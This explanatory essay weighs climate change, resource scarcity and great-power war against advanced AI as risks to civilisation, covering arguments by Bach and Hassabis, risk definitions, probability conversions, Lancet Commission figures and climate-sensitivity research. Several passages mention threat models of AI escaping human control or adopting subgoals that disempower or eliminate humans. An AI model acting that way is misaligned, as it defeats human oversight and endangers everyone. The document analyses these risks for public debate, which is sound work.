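# Climate Change, Resource Scarcity and Great-Power War Compared with Advanced AI as Risks to Civilisation

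## The claim, who makes it, and the terms needed to judge it

Climate change, resource scarcity and war between great powers are long-standing worries about the future of civilisation. The great powers are the few states with the greatest military and economic strength, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia. Advanced AI is a newer worry. The term means AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at most intellectual work, including superintelligence. Researchers, company heads and governments disagree about which of these dangers is the greatest, and the answer affects whether to build such AI quickly, slowly or not at all.

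One position in this debate combines two claims. The ranking claim is that climate change, resource scarcity and great-power war together pose a greater risk to civilisation than advanced AI. The acceptance claim is that people should accept a risky technology because things are certain, or nearly certain, to end badly without it. Advocates often make both claims together, although evidence for one may not support the other.

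### How advocates put it

Joscha Bach, a German cognitive scientist and AI researcher, made the argument at length in *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, a 2023 interview with Michaël Trazzi on the podcast The Inside View. "Per default, we are dead," Bach said. His reasoning starts from the growth of the human population, which stood at a few hundred million for much of the agricultural age and then rose very quickly to billions. He doubts that anyone can make the resulting way of life stable.

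Bach compares humanity to locusts, though he allowed that he might have the biology wrong. In his account, locusts are normally harmless grasshoppers. Once enough of them start to breed fast and strip the land, the others do better by joining in than by holding back, and they all face years of ruined food supply. Similarly, a country that restrains its consumption will fall behind less restrained ones. Bach sees the same problem with global warming. There may be remedies, such as growing forests and sinking the wood where it cannot rot, or putting aerosols into the atmosphere to cool the planet, but he doubts that the world can coordinate to use them.

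Bach explained that by "dead" he meant the end of a technological civilisation that lives in peace with abundant food and resources, not necessarily full extinction. When Trazzi asked how likely it was that half of the people now alive would die within 50 years from causes other than AI, Bach would not give a number. The timescale is also unclear. Part of his case is that humans do not look like a species that lasts for tens of millions of years, which may well be true but does not settle what will happen in the next century. Trazzi pointed out that listeners would hear a claim about the next 100 or 200 years, and that this is a much bigger claim.

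Bach returned to the subject in a talk at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness in late May 2025. According to Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach* (2025), he argued that delaying AI poses a bigger existential threat to humanity than building it too fast, and said he was more afraid that "we don't build AI".

Demis Hassabis, cofounder of Google DeepMind and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, holds a milder view. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, quotes him saying he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming, and he likened AI to the cavalry. Hassabis expects only more technology to work on climate change, because he does not think collective action will happen quickly enough.

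Hassabis also argues that scarcity is a major source of conflict, though not the only one, because when resources are limited, dealings between people ultimately become zero-sum, meaning one side gains only what another loses. He says AI could help to deliver fusion power, better batteries and new superconductors. Energy would then cost almost nothing, desalination plants could end water shortages, and cheap rocket fuel would make asteroid mining possible, though the infrastructure for mining would take decades to build. Perrigo objected that land would still be finite and that somebody would own the wealth from the asteroids. Hassabis conceded that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with that.

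### The argument in four premises

Neither Bach nor Hassabis sets the argument out in steps. In full, it needs something like these:

1. The status quo ends badly, certainly or nearly so.
2. Advanced AI is less dangerous than the status quo.
3. Advanced AI would mend what makes the status quo end badly.
4. No third option is as good.

The conclusion is that humanity should accept the risk of advanced AI. "Status quo" here means the course the world would follow without the risky technology, including expected policy and ordinary technical progress. For example, solar panels would keep getting cheaper, and governments would sign the treaties they were already likely to sign. We need evidence to judge whether this course must end badly and whether AI would change it.

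The argument depends on all four premises. For example, if AI were less dangerous than the status quo but did nothing to make it safer, building AI would add a smaller danger to a larger one and leave the world worse off.

Bach comes closest to holding the full set of views. He called it "possible, but it's not super likely" that AI would obliterate humanity in an adversarial act. He imagines AI mending the present course by privately advising everyone who makes a decision. An adviser could work out what a purchase or a business plan would mean for the whole species. This would help where people do harm out of ignorance, but it is less obvious that it would help the locusts. Bach himself describes their predicament as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do. Even a locust with perfect foresight would still defect. The parties need some way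 to bind one another to cooperate, which better forecasts alone do not provide.

Hassabis's optimism about the next 50 years depends on people building AI "correctly", and he does not claim that AI is less dangerous than the status quo. He considers the risk significant but told Perrigo that nobody yet knows enough to quantify it. His two main worries are that malicious users, from individuals to rogue nations, could use AI to cause harm, and that humans could lose control of increasingly autonomous systems.

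Bach and Trazzi also disagree about the premise that there is no third option. Bach asked Trazzi whether anything had ever got better because people delayed it. He thinks early restrictions on cars or the internet would have produced the same technologies later and in worse form, whereas laws that responded to actual harms worked fairly well. Trazzi offered the Cuban missile crisis as a case where holding back had helped. Bach replied that nobody had wanted a nuclear war in the first place, so nobody had delayed one. Bach also thinks human-level AI is pretty much certain to arrive, and that the only open questions are who builds it and how. If he is right, a world without advanced AI is not an option, and the acceptance claim has much less practical relevance.

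Hassabis has since moved towards supporting slower AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Hassabis said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). A month later he was calling for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities, The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reported. A person can consistently want AI's help and want it developed more slowly, but anyone who wants both accepts that there is a third option, and so gives up premise 4 as an argument for haste.

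### Why the two claims can come apart

The ranking claim compares the sizes of two dangers. The acceptance claim depends on how the total danger with AI compares with the total danger without it. Two hypothetical worlds show the difference, assuming the dangers in them are independent of one another.

Suppose climate change, scarcity and war together carry a 20% chance of ruin this century, and advanced AI carries 5%. The ranking claim is then true. But suppose also that AI helps little with the other three, lowering their combined risk only to 18%. The chance of getting through the century with AI is then 0.82 × 0.95, or about 78%, against 80% without it. The acceptance claim fails in this case because building AI makes matters slightly worse, and ruin was far from certain without it.

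In the other world, climate change, scarcity and war together carry only a 10% risk and AI carries 30%, so the ranking claim is false. This world also faces another danger, such as a series of engineered plagues, with a 95% chance of ruining it. Without AI, the chance of ruin is 1 − (0.90 × 0.05), or 95.5%. If AI would remove every danger except its own, the chance falls to 30%. Accepting AI is then a good bet, unless something safer would also remove those dangers.

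According to Benzinga, Bach in 2025 compared building AI too slowly with building it too fast. Because he was comparing courses of action, his remark supports the acceptance claim more directly than the ranking claim. Hassabis does not rank the dangers.

### The opposing view

On the opposing view, advanced AI is a larger risk than climate change, scarcity and great-power war. It also makes those three worse.

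Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, said of AI that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Ball's October 2026 essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, quotes him alongside Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, who estimated the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". Ball is unpersuaded. He thinks that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on public debate, and that critics should challenge this framing before they argue about probabilities. His scepticism only partly supports Bach, because doubting that AI will cause extinction doesn't require believing that it will rescue people.

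Common Dreams' *If You're Driving Off a Cliff, Do You Need a Faster Car?* argues that AI makes other dangers worse. It says that more computing will probably demand more energy, though it notes that some people disagree, and that AI lets already powerful people do more, faster. Bach's own argument that a ban would not hold also supports this charge. He told Trazzi that any major power without human-level AI must fear that a rival will build it first and control the world, so all of them have an incentive to try. This describes an arms race between great powers, which is one of the dangers that AI was supposed to relieve.

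### Terms for outcomes and risks

Coxon was talking about everyone dying, and Bach about the end of a comfortable technological civilisation. Ranking these dangers means little until both men are talking about the same outcome. Benthall (2026) makes a related complaint in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. He takes the phrase in his title from Samuel Marks and asks what outcomes are similarly bad to extinction.

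Extinction is the death of all humans. Existential catastrophe, which is one answer to Benthall's question, includes extinction but also covers any permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, as might happen under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. People can disagree about what counts as humanity's potential. Bach expects systems smarter than people to take over many of the decisions people now make, and to make them better. Others would regard the same future as an existential catastrophe.

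Civilisational collapse is the loss of large-scale industry, trade and government across most of the world, from which recovery may be possible. It is the closest match for what Bach meant by "dead". A permanent collapse would also be an existential catastrophe, so converting an estimate of one into an estimate of the other depends heavily on the odds of recovery. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, often set at 10% or more within a few years. At today's population that is more than 800 million deaths, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War.

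A risk factor raises the chance of a catastrophe without directly causing it. In Hassabis's account, scarcity is a risk factor because it leads to conflict, and the conflict kills people. A great-power war could be both a direct cause, by destroying cities, and a risk factor, by ending the cooperation that keeps other dangers in check.

Risks also differ in how they depend on time. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. For example, each year that nuclear arsenals are kept ready to fire brings another chance of a false alarm or a crisis that escalates. Transition risk is the one-off risk of moving from one condition to another, such as by building superintelligent AI. Much of the disagreement over how quickly to make such a transition comes from this difference. If the present state is high-risk, that is a reason to leave it soon. But a transition may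 go better if people prepare first, and waiting a few years does not by itself make it more dangerous.

Benthall also gives a formula from risk analysis, R = H × E × V, in which risk is the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times the vulnerability of what is exposed. The formula helps to avoid mistaking the chance of an event for the chance of its worst outcome. If a war had a one-in-three chance of happening and a one-in-fifty chance of causing collapse once it happened (both figures are invented), the chance of collapse from war would be about 0.7%.

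### Converting between annual and long-period probabilities

Risk estimates cover different periods. Hubinger's covers a decade, while those of the philosopher Toby Ord cover a century. Such figures are easier to compare when converted to a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet.

Suppose that the chance of a great-power war is one in three over 30 years, and that the hazard rate, h, stays the same throughout. The world avoids war in any one year with probability 1 − h, so it avoids war for 30 years running with probability (1 − h)³⁰. That must equal two thirds. Taking the thirtieth root of two thirds gives 0.9866, so h is about 1.34% a year. Analysts who treat time as continuous use −ln(2/3)/30 instead and get 1.35%, a difference too small to matter here. In general, for a probability P over n years:

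h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), and P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

Dividing one third by 30 gives 1.11% a year, which is too low. A 1.11% annual chance produces only a 28.5% chance over 30 years, because each later year adds to the total only if the event has not already happened. At a constant annual rate, a one-in-three chance over 30 years becomes about 74% over a century. Multiplying one third by 100/30 instead gives 111%, which is impossible.

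The assumption of a constant rate is often doubtful. A hazard of 3% a year for ten tense years, followed by 0.5% a year for twenty calmer ones, also gives a one-in-three chance over 30 years. If the rate then stayed at 0.5%, the chance over the full century would be about 53%.

Transition risks need the most care because they may not be spread evenly over time. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance over ten years does not imply a 65% chance over a century, which would require the risk to stay at about 1.05% a year. If most of the danger lies in the few years when people first build superintelligent AI, a world that gets through those years safely faces much less risk afterwards, and the figure for the century may be only a little higher than the figure for the decade.

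## Choosing the outcome and the period to compare

Anyone ranking advanced AI against climate change, resource scarcity and great-power war has to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, which is the set of policies and technical progress they assume over that period. A careless choice of any of these can decide the ranking before anyone considers the evidence.

### Which outcome to count

Extinction is the most clearly defined outcome, because analysts can agree on whether anyone is alive without agreeing on what makes a civilisation worth having. People who care a great deal about future generations have another reason to focus on it, since it would leave no future generations. But there is no historical rate of human extinction to extrapolate from, so estimates rely heavily on judgement. Counting only extinction also leaves out a war that kills half of humanity, as well as most of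 what Bach fears.

Counting existential catastrophes also brings in permanent collapses, which are nearly as bad as extinction for someone concerned with the very long run. But the definition depends on humanity's "potential". In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that existing definitions of existential risk are poorly suited to risk assessment because they are imprecise and depend on a contested picture of a good future. Suppose a war left a stable farming world of one billion people. An analyst who thinks humanity's potential lies in settling the galaxy would call that an existential catastrophe, while one content with the farming world would not, so the two could report different risks even if they agreed on every fact about the war.

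Kemp's objection is a good one about measurement, but it doesn't show that permanence is unimportant. One remedy is to estimate the chances of collapse and recovery separately, so that readers can see which estimate they dispute. Another is to use thresholds that anyone could check. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) defined one category of risk by the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply.

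Civilisational collapse, recoverable or not, is the outcome closest to the wording of the ranking claim, which is about risk to civilisation. It also matters to people alive today, even if civilisation would recover centuries later. But collapse is hard to define, because analysts have to decide how much trade must stop, in how many countries and for how long. Past collapses were regional, so they are an uncertain guide to a global one.

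Deaths are easier to count and can be compared with those from wars and epidemics. But a simple count treats the deaths of a child and a 90-year-old as equal, and it leaves out injury and illness. Health researchers therefore use the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost. Dying 30 years early counts as about 30 DALYs, and living for ten years with an illness that takes away a fifth of a person's health counts as two.

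### What the Lancet Commission measured

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health used disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) to compare climate change, war and AI on one scale. It published its findings in October 2026 after three years of work. Its chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle.

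For each threat, the researchers modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one from 2025 to 2100, and calculated the difference in DALYs between them. World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* calls this difference the "amenable" burden, meaning the health loss that policy could still prevent. The final list included seventeen threats.

The Commission gave malicious AI and nuclear war followed by famine the special label "extinction potential", though it considered both unlikely to cause extinction this century. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that the researchers left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so improbable before 2100. They also left out mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger.

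Climate change and conventional armed conflict are among the other 15 threats, alongside smoking, air pollution, antimicrobial resistance and natural pandemics. Each passed a threshold of one billion DALYs, roughly the health loss from two COVID-19 pandemics. Accounts differ on what the threshold applies to, and a threat could pass under one account but not the other. Dockrill describes it as avoidable loss. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) quotes Kanem at the launch describing it as the total loss forecast in the reference scenario, the Commission's central projection.

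The climate figure of 1.89 billion DALYs is the difference between a world that warms by about 1.8°C and one that warms by 4.4°C, according to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026). It covers direct harms that researchers can already measure, such as harm from extreme heat and air pollution. It excludes displacement, drought and effects on mental health, so the true burden is probably larger.

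Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, gives a forecast of 81 million deaths from conventional conflict by 2100, mostly in Africa. If each death meant losing 40 years of healthy life, the deaths alone would come to roughly 3.2 billion DALYs. Policy could prevent only part of that total.

| Threat | Extinction potential by 2100 | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 | Deaths by 2100 |
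|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | No | 23.1 billion | – |
| Malicious AI | Yes | 10.4 billion | – |
| Nuclear war with famine | Yes | 9.35 billion | 133 million (avoidable) |
| Climate change | No | 1.89 billion | – |
| Conventional conflict | No | Over 1 billion | 81 million (forecast) |

Despite its name, the Commission's "malicious AI" category covers loss of control as well as misuse, such as a terrorist designing a virus with a chatbot's help. A passage Cribb quotes from the report lists "agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence" as a pathway to disaster, in which AI systems adopt subgoals that lead to the disempowerment or elimination of humans. The 10.4 billion figure covers the whole category, so it doesn't separate the danger of people using AI to do harm from the danger of AI that nobody controls. The difference matters for policy because keeping dangerous models away from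 terrorists would do little about a model that escapes the control of a well-meaning company.

### How the ranking changes with the measure

Measured in avoidable DALYs, obesity is more than twice as great a threat as AI, and low educational attainment (16.1 billion) and income inequality (13.8 billion) are also greater threats than AI. If the measure is instead the chance of human extinction by 2100, only AI and nuclear war remain.

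The two rankings differ so much because the AI and nuclear figures are averages over very different futures. If AI killed nine billion people and each lost 40 years of healthy life, the loss would be 360 billion DALYs. That is about 35 times the Commission's figure for AI, and more than the 246 billion DALYs it forecasts for all disease and injury worldwide between 2025 and 2100. Multiplying this loss by a small probability makes it smaller than the toll of obesity. That is reasonable when a health minister has to divide a budget, but it hides how large the loss could be, which is what most worries people who fear extinction.

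DALYs also leave out the people who would never be born. Dockrill notes that in the Commission's projections, education reduces illness partly by slowing population growth, because there are then fewer people to fall ill. Taken to its limit, this way of counting absurdly favours a world with no people, because it would have no disease. DALYs work well enough for comparing outcomes with similar numbers of people, but anyone who values future generations has good reason not to use them to compare a threat that could cause extinction with one that could not.

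Another problem is that avoidable loss differs from danger. A certain disaster that nobody could do anything about would score zero, because its best and worst scenarios would be identical. Bach believes that without AI, disaster is close to certain and unavoidable on the present course. The Commission's numbers cannot be used to test this belief, because the researchers chose threats that governments, funders and industry can realistically reduce.

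The Commission's categories also fit the ranking claim poorly. Resource scarcity is not among the 17 threats, and childhood malnutrition is only a partial substitute. Great-power war is split between nuclear conflict and conventional war, which both include other wars. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would count as nuclear conflict, and most of the 81 million deaths from conventional war would presumably come from wars in which no great power is a main party.

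### Why the burdens cannot be added

The ranking claim would seem to hold, at least on this measure, if the risks on one side are added together. Climate change and nuclear war come to 11.24 billion DALYs, slightly more than AI's 10.4 billion, even before conventional conflict is included.

The Commission calculated each burden separately, but the burdens overlap. A man who is obese and has high blood pressure might die of a heart attack 30 years early, when treating either condition would have saved him. The obesity and blood pressure calculations would each count those 30 years, so adding them would give 60 years when he lost only 30. Similarly, a child who starves because a drought and a war struck together might be counted under both climate change and conflict.

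Adding the separate estimates can also give too low a total. The Commission stresses that its threats are interconnected, and if crop failures make war more likely, the two together may do more harm than the estimates suggest. Because the total could be too high or too low, a lead of 0.84 billion DALYs is too small to show which side is larger. A sound total would need a single model in which the threats occur together and each lost year is counted once.

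### Which period to count

Forecasts about AI often cover a decade, because many people who worry about AI expect the critical transition soon. Forecasters also have some record of success over ten years. But a ten-year comparison leaves out most of the harm from climate change, which accumulates slowly, and would make almost any slow danger look minor next to AI.

The year 2100 is a convenient endpoint because climate and population projections commonly use it, but it excludes later harm. Europa Press notes that without drastic cuts in emissions, climate losses will keep growing after 2100. Cribb goes further and interprets the Commission's findings to mean that climate change poses a real risk of extinction in later centuries.

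Slow dangers matter more over millennia, as do the asteroids and supervolcanoes that the Commission excluded. Bach's observation that humans do not look like a long-lived species applies to this timescale. But a forecast for the year 4000 has to make assumptions about institutions and technology that nobody can know to be right, and people will have had many chances to change course by then.

To see how much the period matters, suppose that nuclear war carries a steady 0.1% annual risk of collapse, and that building superintelligent AI carries a one-off 10% risk, all of it within the next ten years. Both numbers are invented.

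| Period | Steady 0.1% a year | One-off 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 10% |
| 75 years | 7.2% | 10% |
| 1,000 years | 63.2% | 10% |

The steady risk overtakes the one-off risk after about 105 years. Two people who accepted all of these numbers could still disagree about which danger was greater if one considered their own lifetime and the other considered the next thousand years. State risks build up over time and transition risks do not, so a longer period almost always favours the ranking claim.

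For most purposes, 2100 is the best compromise as an end date. It is late enough to include a good deal of climate damage and early enough that present decisions still matter. Including an estimate for the next decade as well helps show how much of the risk is near-term.

### Which baseline to assume

An estimate of risk also depends on what it assumes the world will do about the danger. A current-policy baseline assumes that governments keep their present policies. A worst-case baseline assumes that governments abandon those policies, or that everything else goes badly. The right baseline for judging the acceptance claim is the status quo, which should usually be somewhat better than current policy because it allows for expected improvements.

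The Commission's climate figure of 1.89 billion DALYs, for example, is the difference in health losses between 1.8°C of warming and its worst scenario, 4.4°C. In 2025, the UN Environment Programme projected roughly 2.8°C for this century if current policies continue. If health losses rose in proportion to warming, the difference between 1.8°C and 2.8°C would be about 0.73 billion DALYs. Harm probably rises faster than temperature, which would make the figure smaller still. Climate change would then fall below the one-billion line, unless the effects that the researchers couldn't quantify raised the total enough.

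The Commission seems to have calculated its figures for AI and nuclear war differently from its climate figure. Europa Press says the AI and nuclear war figures account for probability as well as impact, but describes the climate figure simply as the gap between two levels of warming. If the researchers did not discount the 4.4°C scenario for its low likelihood, the published comparison overstates climate risk relative to the other two in this respect, and AI's figure is still more than five times as large as the climate figure.

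Mixing baselines in this way is among the commonest errors in the debate. To see what it can do, take two invented dangers:

- Danger A has a 5% chance of killing two billion people and otherwise kills 20 million. On average it kills 119 million.
- Danger B has a 10% chance of killing three billion people and otherwise kills nobody. On average it kills 300 million.

Danger B is worse than danger A in both the worst case and the average. But comparing A's worst case (two billion) with B's average (300 million) would make A look almost seven times as bad as B. Comparing B's worst case with A's average would make B look about 25 times as bad as A, although B's average is only 2.5 times A's.

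Both mistakes turn up in arguments about AI. When Bach says "per default, we are dead", he treats the bad outcome of the present course as the expected one, while he judges AI by what he thinks likely. On the other side, it is easy to compare human extinction by AI with a mid-range projection of climate damage. A fair comparison matches worst case with worst case or average with average, and makes equally optimistic assumptions about human effort for both risks. If the climate estimate assumes that solar power keeps getting cheaper, the AI estimate should assume that safety research continues too.

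### Two familiar rankings that measure something else

The Doomsday Clock often appears in these arguments. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who worked on the first atomic bombs, has published it since 1947 as a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 the *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board set it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The board considers nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and technologies such as AI, and gives its overall judgement as a single time.

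In January the board announced that it had moved the clock from 89 seconds to midnight to 85, but this move does not correspond to any stated change in the chance of catastrophe by any stated date. Because the board combines all of the dangers in one setting, nobody can tell from it whether AI contributes more than climate change. The clock also moves slowly by design. It stood at seven minutes to midnight before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and did not move during it.

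The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, surveyed more than 1,300 experts and leaders for its *Global Risks Report 2026*, which ranks dangers separately. Asked which risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, they most often chose geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals), followed by armed conflict between states. Over ten years, they ranked extreme weather first, adverse outcomes of AI fifth and shortages of natural resources sixth.

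The ten-year list doesn't clearly support the ranking claim, because respondents were rating how severe they expected each risk to be, on a scale from one to seven. Someone who was sure that floods and heatwaves would do serious damage by 2036, and saw a 5% chance that AI would kill everyone, could consistently give extreme weather the higher score. The scale can't capture the difference between a disaster that costs a great deal of money and one that leaves no survivors, and the survey didn't measure the probability of either.

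## Estimating the risk from climate change

Climate change can cause mass death only through a series of steps. People emit greenhouse gases, which build up in the atmosphere and trap heat. How much the planet warms depends on its sensitivity to those gases. The warming damages harvests, coasts and human health, which may kill people or cause societies to break down. Scientists can measure and model the early steps fairly well, but they know much less about the last ones, which matter most for estimating the risk of catastrophe or extinction.

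### Emissions and projected warming

In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases with the same warming effect as 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, give or take 5.5 billion, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Emissions were about the same as in 2024. Their growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

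UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level add around 0.1°C to peak warming. Humans had already warmed the planet by 1.37°C in 2025, according to the University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster*. If emissions stayed flat until 2100, warming would therefore reach about 2.9°C.

Detailed projections of current policy give similar answers. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports UNEP's October 2026 projection as 2.8°C of warming, or 2.6°C if countries deliver their latest pledges in full. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.7°C for current policies, with a range of 2.2–3.4°C, and 2.1°C if governments also meet their long-term targets. The status quo, which includes expected improvements in policy, probably leads to warming of between 2.1°C and 2.7°C.

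Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, explain that the 2.8°C in the previous year's report was a level that warming had a 66% chance of staying below. Warming therefore had about a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2.8°C, and UNEP's central estimate was lower than that figure.

The outlook has improved since countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, when policies pointed to just under 4°C of warming. But Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has stalled for five years, with rollbacks in some countries cancelling out advances in others.

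### Why much higher warming is possible

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of CO₂ above its pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million (ppm). If S is the sensitivity and C is the new concentration, the eventual warming from CO₂ alone is roughly:

warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

The carbon dioxide concentration today is about 425 ppm, and on a middling emissions path it would reach around 600 ppm by 2100. That would eventually cause 3.3°C of warming if climate sensitivity is 3°C, or 5.5°C if it is 5°C. Warming in 2100 would be lower, because the oceans take centuries to heat up fully.

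High sensitivities are hard to rule out because sensitivity is calculated by dividing by an uncertain number. It equals the extra heat that doubled CO₂ traps, about 3.9 watts per square metre, divided by the extra heat that escapes to space for each degree of warming. If 1.3 watts escape per degree, the sensitivity is 3.0°C. If the true figure is 0.4 watts higher, the sensitivity falls by only 0.7°C, to 2.3°C, but if it is 0.4 watts lower, the sensitivity rises by 1.3°C, to 4.3°C. Clouds are the main source of uncertainty, because warming can thin the low clouds that reflect sunlight.

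For decades, scientists put climate sensitivity, the long-term warming caused by doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide, between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. In its latest assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, narrowed its likely range to 2.5–4°C and its very likely range to 2–5°C. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp 2023) warns that doubling greenhouse gas concentrations would still carry an 18% chance of 4.5°C or more. That figure is at the pessimistic end of the evidence, since a Skeptical Science article by the team behind a major 2020 assessment puts the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C at 6–18%.

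Newer studies disagree about whether the upper end should come down. *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2026) estimates a sensitivity of 2.8°C, with a 90% range of 2.1–4.0°C, using evidence from the Pliocene, a warm epoch about three million years ago when CO₂ levels were close to today's. The Pliocene also had smaller ice sheets and different vegetation and topography. Using five atmospheric models, the researchers found that these differences had warmed the North Atlantic and Southern Ocean in a pattern that reduced cloud cover and amplified the heat. Today's CO₂ does not produce the same pattern, so they corrected for it. Without that correction, recent reconstructions, which show that the Pliocene was about 4°C warmer than pre-industrial times, would suggest a sensitivity near 5°C.

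Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, used a different method and reached a more worrying estimate, a transient climate response of 1.9–2.6°C. The transient climate response is the warming at the time CO₂ doubles if it rises by 1% a year. It is lower than the equilibrium figure but more useful for forecasting this century. The central figure is 2.25°C, compared with the IPCC's 1.8°C, according to Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*. Earlier researchers had discounted the hottest climate models because those models simulated more warming than thermometers recorded. Gyuleva and her colleagues found that natural variation had temporarily held temperatures down during the years used for that test. They also checked the models against satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the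 atmosphere.

Aris applies the 25% increase to a projection of 2.6°C and gets 3.25°C. This is probably too high, because part of that 2.6°C has already happened and been measured. Applying the increase only to future warming would raise Climate Action Tracker's central figure from 2.7°C to about 3.0°C, and the top of its range from 3.4°C to about 3.9°C.

Other recent work does not settle the matter. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues included the record heat of 2023 and 2024 and still estimated a transient response of about 1.8°C. Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi (2026), in *Recent cloud controlling factor analyses indicate higher climate sensitivity*, found that evidence on clouds raises estimates of equilibrium sensitivity. According to *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025), scientists could pin down equilibrium sensitivity by the end of the century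 if it is low, but 80 more years of observations would not be enough if it is high.

Some alarming figures also mix up eventual warming with warming by 2100. Kemp cites an estimate by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman that 700 ppm gives about a 10% chance of more than 6°C of warming by the end of the century. By the formula above, 700 ppm produces 6°C only if the sensitivity is about 4.5°C, and even then the warming would take centuries. Such warming would be terrible for later generations, but it should not count in full towards the risk before 2100.

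### How warming could kill on a huge scale

**Heat and humidity.** People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. Scientists measure the combination of heat and humidity with the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach. In 2010 Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued that a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C for about six hours would kill even a healthy person resting in the shade. They calculated that regions with such heat would start to appear at about 7°C of global warming, and that at 11–12°C they would cover most of the places where people now live.

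The practical limit is lower. In experiments at Pennsylvania State University, young, healthy volunteers could no longer keep their body temperature stable at wet-bulb temperatures of around 31°C. Older people are more vulnerable. Climate Action Tracker counts more than 50,000 heat deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026.

R. Daniel Bressler's *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) estimates that there would be 83 million temperature-related deaths by 2100 if the world warmed by about 4°C. That is about a tenth of the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, and the deaths would be spread over 80 years instead of a few. A much larger toll would probably require people to lose their protection, for example through a long power cut during a heatwave in a region of several hundred million people.

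World trade can usually make up for a bad harvest in one country, but not so easily for bad harvests in several large exporters at once. Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues studied the four countries that export most of the world's maize. In a 2018 paper, they found almost no chance, in the present climate, that all four would lose more than 10% of their crop in the same year. The chance rose to 7% a year at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. Such a loss could happen within decades, and a food shock can spread in months. But a 10% loss of one crop is far from mass starvation, since much of the world's maize goes to animals and fuel, and farmers can change what they plant.

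**Sea-level rise.** The IPCC projects a rise of roughly 0.4–0.8 metres by 2100 on an intermediate emissions path. It could not rule out nearly two metres on a very high path if the ice sheets shrink unusually fast. Over the next 2,000 years, 2°C of warming would raise the sea by two to six metres. This could eventually submerge many of the world's great cities, but people would usually have decades to build defences or move. The danger this century is mostly in poor, crowded deltas, where a storm surge can kill many thousands of people in a night.

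The Atlantic overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Fresh water from melting ice can weaken the sinking. If the circulation collapsed, northern Europe would cool sharply and tropical rain belts would shift. One study of Britain found that the share of land suitable for growing crops would fall from 32% to 7% without large-scale irrigation.

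Estimates of when the Atlantic overturning circulation might collapse vary widely. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used past sea-surface temperatures to predict a collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range of 2025–2095. The IPCC had medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would occur before 2100. In 2025 Jonathan Baker and colleagues tested 34 climate models under extreme conditions and found that the circulation weakened but did not shut down completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up. The same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that run beyond 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation eventually shut down in 70% of the high-emission simulations and 25% of the low-emission ones. The circulation could therefore pass the point of no return this century, with much of the damage coming in the next.

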